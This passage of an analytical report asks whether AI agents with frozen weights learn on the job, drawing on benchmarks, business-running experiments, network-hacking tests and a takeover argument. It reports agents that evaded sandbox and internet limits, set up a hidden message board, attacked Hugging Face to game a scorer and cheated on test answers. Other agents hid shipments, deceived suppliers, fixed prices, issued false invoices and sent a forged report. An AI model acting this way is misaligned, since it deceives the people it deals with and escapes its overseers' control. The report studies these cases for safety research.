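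Three models did the tasks both in sequence and independently. Their average score was 0.44 independently and 0.51 in sequence, and scores were higher in sequence in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. By the formula from Continual Learning Bench, this is a gain of about 13%, although the two benchmarks are too different for a close comparison. Scores improved most in healthcare. In mathematics, Opus 4.7 did slightly worse in sequence.

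Some of the improvement may have come from learning what form of answer the grader accepted. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on healthcare questions with one exact answer, but stayed at 0.50 on healthcare tasks that a program checked. An agent can't know the expected wording or format of an answer until it has received feedback, and an agent that starts afresh never gets any. Learning an employer's preferred format is a modest kind of learning on the job.

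Guan and colleagues then tested whether the skill files themselves helped. They ran two of the models in three fields again, this time with the earlier tasks and feedback in the context window but no skill files. The average scores, counting only tasks where every version produced a valid answer, were:

| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Earlier work and feedback | 0.585 |
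| Earlier work, feedback and skill files | 0.582 |

On average, therefore, nearly all the improvement came from plain context, but the results varied by kind of task. The skill files helped more often when an answer had to match exactly, while plain context usually did better on open-ended questions. A written procedure helps an agent fill in a form correctly, but it may push the agent towards an old solution when a new case requires judgement.

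The older model GPT-4o wrote more skill files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. It tended to write a new file for each narrow case instead of combining several cases into a general method.

### Whether there is anything to reuse

Two memory systems may do equally well only because the tasks give them little to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with two kinds of task sequence, covering coding, research and reasoning about language. In one kind, later tasks were designed so that an agent could reuse evidence, procedures or partial solutions from earlier ones. The other kind combined tasks without ensuring that anything would carry over.

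The designed sequences showed much more clearly which systems could take in and use new experience than the ordinary sequences, which did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones. Without the designed connections, or on separate test tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents perform worse.

This may explain why skill files and plain context tied in Guan and colleagues' results. They ordered their tasks to encourage reuse, but this increased the overlap in skills only slightly. In one check, the five preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the skills a task needed, compared with 20.4% in random order. Skill files might do better in a job where the same procedure comes up every day.

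Keeping unrelated lessons apart can also help. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code from several recurring families of tasks. Compared with never updating its memory, its average score was 0.055 higher when it looked only at lessons from the same family and about 0.008 lower when it used one shared memory. An agent in an office would have to work out for itself which family a new task belonged to, and the agent in the disease task failed at something very similar.

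### Where the benchmarks agree and clash

Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench are the two benchmarks that fully compare keeping experience with discarding it. On both, agents with frozen weights usually improve when they keep their experience, though by much less than the maximum. These results and those of Shu and colleagues also show that remembering more can make an agent worse. The *Continual Learning Exam* neither supports nor contradicts these findings, because it did not measure how the agents would have performed without their experience.

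The results differ more for memory systems. Asawa and colleagues found that most did worse than plain context, Guan and colleagues found no overall difference, and Shu and colleagues found that how well they do depends on how much the tasks have in common. The last finding can largely explain why the other two differ. It also means a company can't choose a memory system from a leaderboard unless the leaderboard's tasks repeat in roughly the way its own work does.

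Healthcare showed the largest improvement of any field in ContinualSkillBench, but the disease task showed the least learning in Continual Learning Bench. Seven of the 12 systems did worse on that task with their history than without it, though often by less than the margin of error. One important difference is feedback. Guan and colleagues gave agents an evaluation after every task, while agents in the disease task never found out how accurate their estimates were and had to notice for themselves when one study conflicted with another. The disease task was also difficult in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, but it suggests that these agents learn much less without it.

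This matters for the argument about takeover because the agent that sent a forged report to the electricity regulator faced a situation more like the disease task than the healthcare questions.

### Months of work, opponents and weight updates

None of the four benchmarks follows an agent through months of real work. The longest task in Continual Learning Bench has 120 poker hands, and its developers say longer tests would cost more and be harder to check. *MetaClaw* (2026) is somewhat longer, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, or about two months. But a simulated day in its main part has only 10 to 15 questions, far less work than a clerk does in a real day. *EvoLink-Bench* (November 2026) varies how much other work comes between practising a skill and needing it again, although its sequences average only 14 tasks. Other researchers are extending these tests to machine-learning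 research, as in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), and to unfamiliar environments, as in ARC-AGI-3. Companies have also left agents to run small businesses for weeks, which is closer to a real job but much harder to control as an experiment.

The benchmarks also leave out people who resist. The only opponents in Continual Learning Bench are poker programs with fixed strategies. One always calls and never bluffs, however often it loses. A human player would notice an opponent exploiting this habit and change it. The database changes halfway through, but in the same way whatever the agent does. A suspicious regulator would react to what the agent did, and its staff might give the agent false information. A high score on these benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence that an AI could learn its way into control of an institution that was trying to stop it.

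The systems in all four benchmarks learned without changing their models' weights. Frozen weights could explain their modest gains, but so could poor judgement that weight updates would not fix, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Continual Learning Bench accepts systems that learn in any way, and Asawa and colleagues hope other researchers will submit some that update their weights. The most useful comparison would run the same model on the same 301 problems twice, once with notes and once with weight updates. If the model needed fewer queries after the database changed when it used weight updates than when it used notes, and did not forget how to fix bugs in the meantime, that would be much better evidence that frozen weights hold agents back than any score the benchmark has produced.

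## AI agents left to run for weeks or months

Since early 2025, several organisations have left AI agents to run small businesses and simulated companies, or to play video games, for weeks or months. These experiments are messier than benchmarks, and none included a comparison run in which the agent forgot everything each day. But they last longer, and many of the agents have to deal with suppliers, staff and customers who have their own aims.

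An agent can repeat a mistake for several reasons. Suppose it runs a shop and loses money by giving too many discounts. It may never notice that the discounts are the problem. It may notice, but keep no record for the following week. It may have the record and give a discount anyway. Or the losses may have nothing to do with learning, for instance if the agent had no way to look up what its stock cost. Better storage would help only an agent that noticed the problem but kept no record of it.

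### The shop in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic set up the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. It could also search the web and send emails asking for physical help. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and, without Claudius's knowledge, acted as the wholesalers. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance.

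The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents on a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to it.

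Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this, since employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It had understood the problem well enough to make a plan, but it may then have lost the plan, or still had it in its notes and given in to the next customer who asked.

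Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, a note against discounts would have to overcome a habit in the model's weights every time a customer asked for a discount. Claudius adapted more readily when the change would please a customer than when it would protect the shop's profits. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it began to sell what it called specialty metal items, and when another suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a service for this.

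The notes could also record events that never happened. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after realising that it was April Fool's Day, but its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

### Checklists and a chief executive

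Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, but it had also rewritten the instructions and added new tools. Claudius could now browse the web, set reminders, collect payment before placing an order, and use a database of customers and orders and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost.

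One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists provide institutional memory and help employees avoid common mistakes. In this case, people had noticed what went wrong in the first phase and written the checklist, so Claudius improved without learning from the experience itself.

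Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, and when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Having several copies of a model may therefore produce more experience without improving the model's judgement about it.

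The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one person's claim, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

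By then, Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains, which probably explains some of the improvement. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agents started with $1,000 and went broke buying items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the business into giving away its entire stock. Because people were deliberately looking for weaknesses, this test was closer to the conditions of a takeover attempt than ordinary trade is.

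### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs had already built a simulation of such a business. In the version that Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email and tells a second agent when to restock. A run lasts for up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. One person also played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task. These are some of the results:

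| Player | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | Only one run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best run it tracked average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never discovered.

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date a supplier had estimated by email. They often arrived later in the day, so the attempt to restock failed. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily threats, eventually giving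 the supplier one second to respond. After a similar misunderstanding, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and could not use its tools for about 1,300 messages.

### Whether limited memory caused the breakdowns

Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, along with anything it looked up in its notes. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because long inputs confused them. If so, sales should have stopped around the time an agent's history reached the 30,000-token limit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

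That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, on average, although its memory did not fill until day 111. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81. Even this would not show that memory caused the breakdowns, because a model that wrote little each day would take longer to fill its memory and might also take longer to break down for some other reason.

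The timing is also a poor test of another explanation, that the agents did worse because they lost old information. If that were the cause, sales should stop some time after the memory fills, once something important has dropped out. Seven of the nine models did stop selling after their memory filled, with average delays ranging from two to 51 days.

Two other findings are stronger evidence against memory size as the cause of the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and it performed worse with more. In the typical breakdown, the delivery email and the failed attempt to restock were both recent. The agent had the information it needed but misread it, and a larger memory would not have corrected that mistake.

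Having a notepad did not help much either. The person used it for suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never reread any of them. Writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

### A year with dishonest suppliers

The current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders. They still start with $500, and their final bank balance is their score. The table gives some of the average scores from September 2026, including three added in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All but the last score in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

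| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. This figure is a calculation, not the result of a person's run. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that amount.

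In the original test, most models became less active after three or four months. Andon Labs finds that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. A model that finds out which suppliers lower their prices when pressed is learning on the job, but the score doesn't separate this learning from bargaining skill the model had on the first day.

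Models that do well at other work may still do poorly on long runs. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the two best models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, yet Fable 5.1 earned only about a third as much as Astra from its vending machine. Its successor, Fable 5.2, ranked 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It identified the task as a possible test, recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, and treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as part of the exam. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its knowledge of the simulation from training does not seem to have helped it run the business.

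Agents can also keep lessons their owners would not want. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Andon Labs also found that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. A model with frozen weights can therefore acquire a lasting bad habit from its own work. But people can read and delete a habit written in a file, which would be much harder if it were in the weights.

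In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but its average balance was $10,530, 27% less than when it had no rivals. Earlier, Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and rejected them all. The opponents in this version respond to what an agent does, unlike the fixed poker programs in Continual Learning Bench, so it is one of the few tests in which the second premise of the takeover argument applies.

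### Twenty machines and a simple program

If agents learned a lot from experience, their businesses should usually grow faster later on. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated network of 20 vending machines in factories, offices, shops, homes and on campuses. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and ran the network for 180 days. All the machines shared one warehouse, deliveries took three days, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The simulation based customer demand on real sales records, but the agents had to infer it from what sold. They could keep a notebook throughout.

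For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and adjusts prices through small trials. It finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan, but the other four models each averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The program also learns, in the narrow way the researchers chose, and it always updates its estimates.

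Five months of feedback produced no visible improvement in business growth. For all five models, average growth was slower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45, and growth slowed in 13 of the 15 individual runs. Some agents wasted less stock or set better prices over time, but extra warehouse and delivery costs could cancel out the gain. Shi and colleagues caution that changes in weather, holidays and existing stock also affect this comparison, so it doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

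The records of individual runs are more informative. Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks, even though some of those products had stopped selling. It had 2,158 units of one of them in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. After the system rejected this, it sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it tried the same four impossible transfers and fixed the error the same way.

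### Pokémon and the AI Village

Pokémon games require no fast reactions, but a player has to explore, remember places and plan over many hours. In February 2025, Anthropic began broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red*. The agent looked at the screen and pressed buttons. It also kept a file of notes, because its context window could hold only a small part of the game. In Anthropic's tests, this model had won three of the game's eight badges, getting much further than earlier Claude models. During the broadcast, it spent about three days in one cave, often going back over the same ground. It was bad at reading the game's simple graphics. If it wrote down the wrong location for an exit, it could still go the wrong way long afterwards because it relied on that note.

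Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the similar game *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness gave Gemini a text map of the places it had visited and separate assistants for finding routes and solving puzzles. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 puts the first complete run at 813 hours, during which Zhang kept improving the harness. A second run, with the finished harness, took about 406 hours. Gemini had no memory of the first run to help it, but the finished harness included changes Zhang had made after seeing what the model needed.

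Google's report also describes how a false belief could enter Gemini's goals and summaries and stay there for a long time. Gemini looked for an item called Tea, which a player needs in a later remake but does not exist in the original game. Its knowledge from training conflicted with its experience in the game, and it was slow to revise its belief. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini also tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. This agrees with the finding that GPT-4o mini ran its vending machine worse with a longer history.

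The AI Village, which the organisation Sage opened to the public in April 2025, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. The first agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. A later group had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Although their weights were frozen, they got 23 people to a park in San Francisco with some human help. They also spent hours on a contact list that did not exist. Through the group chat, each agent had access to both what the others had found out and what they had made up.

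### A shop, a café and fifteen start-ups

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 the company moved on to larger businesses that served the public.

An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote until someone reminded it. If the policy was still in Luna's files, nothing had brought it back into the context window when it was needed. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey,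 2026) adds that such agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them. A good manager would notice the lateness without a prompt. According to Slashdot, a visitor in September found the shop without customers and losing money fast.

Another agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since the spring. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account after two weeks. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) found that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The first customers may have come out of curiosity. Six months was long enough for a manager to learn what the neighbourhood would buy, but many cafés run by people also fail, and no similar café nearby had a human manager for comparison.

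Two other experiments were much shorter. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one that gave seven agents $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 noticed that its first method no longer worked, but it learned the wrong lesson and billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time.

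In December, Andon Labs reported on 15 online businesses that agents had invented and run without human help. Each business had $1,000 and could not send unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up as follows.

| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
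| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence about learning. An agent with no sales gets the kind of sparse feedback the takeover argument describes, and can learn almost nothing except that its offer or advertising isn't working.

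### Where the lessons were lost

The next table sorts the main failures by the point at which learning broke down.

| Experiment | Did not notice the lesson | Noticed it but did not keep it | Kept it but did not apply it | Unrelated to learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Charged $3 for a drink that was free nearby | Brought back discounts within days (or kept the plan and ignored it) | No definite case | Invented a payment account |
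| Vending-Bench | Took a failed restocking for a disaster | No definite case | Never reread its daily summaries | Typed commands as ordinary text |
| Vending-Bench 2 | No definite case | No definite case | No definite case | Treated real problems in the business as exam questions |
| AutoVend | Reordered products that did not sell | Repeated four impossible transfers (or still had the correction in view) | No definite case | Paid for visits that earned less than they cost |
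| Pokémon | Searched for an item that was not in the game | No definite case | No definite case | Misread the screen |
| AI Village | Kept looking for a list that did not exist | No definite case | No definite case | Invented the list |
| 2026 businesses | Responded to blocked emails by sending false invoices | No definite case | Forgot its own policy on lateness | Needed prompts before it would act |

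Sorting the failures involves judgement, and people report dramatic failures more often than dull ones, so the number of entries in each column means little. But the column for failures that better storage would fix has only two entries, and both are doubtful. GLM-5.3-Flash's conversation history carried over from day to day, so the correction from day 163 may still have been in its context window on day 168. If so, the model still had the correction available and did not use it.

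Frozen weights may still contribute to these failures. A system whose experience never changes how it perceives a situation could be expected to miss lessons or fail to apply the ones it has on file. A shopkeeper who has lost money on discounts a dozen times will hesitate before the next one without consulting a note. Weight updates might produce that hesitation in an agent. But they might also entrench wrong conclusions, because an agent that wrongly blames its supplier for a late delivery would be training on its own mistake.

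### Who did the learning

Most of the progress on Vending-Bench 2 comes from better models. Every model runs the same business and starts without notes from earlier runs, yet the average final balance rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to about $10,500 with Grok 4.7. Andon Labs calculates that the record has risen by about $822 a month. Training may now include descriptions of the test, but Fable 5.2's poor result suggests that this does not always help.

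In Project Vend, Anthropic introduced better models while also changing the tools and procedures, so the effect of the models can't be separated from the rest. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the compulsory research and the new tools. A cleaner comparison would have run Sonnet 3.7 with the second phase's tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the first phase's. The Pokémon runs are better evidence for the value of tools, because Gemini's time fell by half after a person improved the harness.

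The agents' own experience seems to have contributed least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered that weekends were busy, Claudius found a market for metal cubes, and any agent that negotiates for a year learns something about its suppliers. But none of these experiments measured how much such discoveries added to profit. A simple test would be to run Vending-Bench 2 for a second year, with half the agents keeping their notes from the first year and the other half starting with blank ones, and compare the two groups' profits.

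In both Project Vend and the Gemini run, people watched an agent fail, worked out why, and built a fix into its environment. This can make an agent useful without changing its weights, but someone has to do it for each job, and Patel said the cost of this work would make AI workers uneconomic.

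## What fixed-weight systems have achieved in unfamiliar environments

AI agents have done far better in some unfamiliar settings than they did running shops. In 2026 they learned new games in fewer moves than people did, broke into a well-protected computer network and solved a famous problem in mathematics, each within hours or days. These results are the best evidence that gaining power might not require updating a model's weights.

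### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Players can press a few keys or click on a square, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. They have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and combine what they learn in early levels to solve later ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

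If people typically need h actions to complete a level and an AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Since each action gives the player a little more experience of the game, this is a measure of sample efficiency.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run with a different reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many smaller or cheaper models still scored below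 10%.

Some of the improvement came from the harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. The harness used for the 99.9% score also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra still scored much higher than the older model in that harness, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

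GPT-6 Astra took good notes, in a compact shorthand it invented for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. But it did much worse with these notes alone than when it also kept its reasoning. An agent that starts each morning with a page of notes is in a similar position to GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness. The results therefore show that a frozen model can learn very efficiently during a session but may lose a lot when it keeps only its notes.

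Training may have prepared the newer models for this kind of game. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps because a model can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles. To make such preparation harder, it kept the ARC-AGI-3 test games private and made them unlike the public examples. If training did help, it taught the models how to learn such games, much as Alex Mallen suggested it could. The models still worked out each new game with fixed weights.

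This is strong evidence against the view that models always learn less than people from each attempt. But the games are a narrow test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had described the games as making the same demands on agents as real tasks, such as dealing with novelty and planning. GPT-6 Astra then scored almost perfectly on the games, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all the office work the model tried. ARC Prize now cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

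### A company network with no planted way in

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike most such simulations, Zero Energy had no planted weaknesses, so the models had to find a route that its builders had not intended.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

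In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since then a rapid advance.

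The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports less dramatic results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular classed as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

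Even so, the test is relevant to learning on the job, because the models knew a great deal about computers in general but had to find out how this particular network worked. They did so in hours, without any change to their weights, because a computer responds almost at once to whatever an agent tries. The absence of defenders also helped, since an agent could make many mistakes without anyone closing the route it was exploring.

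Agents may also benefit from work that other agents have done. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model used the progress another model had made on the same target, saving time and money. The target itself had changed, so the second model did not need the first one's weights or notes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company announced on 16 July that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several of its credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model the system used. It found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with its public models and datasets.

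Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but that they got around both restrictions.

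The agents had turned one of OpenAI's internal file services into a message board. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

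The board let agents in separate runs build on each other's discoveries, and some agents began to specialise. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI copies spread through the economy to pool their learning in a similar way, but through shared weights instead of shared notes. Pooling worked well here partly because the agents were exploring the same computers, so one agent's discovery was directly useful to the rest.

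In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service after it broke down, erasing the messages on the agents' board. The people in charge didn't yet understand what the board was. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July, which showed how much they depended on it. They had kept the habit of looking for a way to share notes, which OpenAI traces to training, during which such messages became more common. The incident therefore involved both lasting changes from training and details the agents learned afterwards.

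The agents also spent days acting on a false belief. Agents must submit a hidden answer in ExploitGym, and most of them had already found a way to get it by cheating. Some had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent got its answer, and they shared this on the board. Many agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack did not raise their scores.

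The agents had plenty of feedback about Hugging Face's computers, because they could see whether an attempt had worked. They apparently had no feedback about the scorer, and they stuck to their mistake about it. The message board made this worse, since hundreds of other agents could act on one agent's misunderstanding.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and revoked the credentials involved. OpenAI took longer, about a week, to realise that its own agents had broken in. The agents had adapted to the rebuilt file service, but for most of July they faced no one who knew about their activity and was trying to stop it.

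### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that begins smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

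OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly explains how the agents shared their progress. They worked in groups and could message other agents in their own group. After a while, OpenAI's coding agent Codex collected the most useful ideas from each group, and staff used them to write new instructions for the other groups. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI does not describe what notes each agent kept for itself.

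The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. A context window of one million tokens could not have held everything a typical agent wrote, and the whole effort would have filled 130,000 such windows. The agents must therefore have done most of their work without seeing most of what the others had produced. Messages and summaries were enough for them to combine that work into a single proof.

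People also steered the work. Nearly 100 agents had first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity. OpenAI's staff decided that this made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, gave the agents the earlier solution, and moved agents from other problems to this one. According to Scientific American, the approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The proof is remarkable, but it does not show that the agents could have chosen the problem and built up the field without people.

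The weights did not stay fixed either, because OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version during the effort. OpenAI does not say whether this version had learned anything from the agents' work on the problem. The switch makes it impossible to tell how far the original model would have got with messages and summaries alone.

### From computers to governments

In all four cases, agents could try many things cheaply and usually find out quickly what each attempt did.

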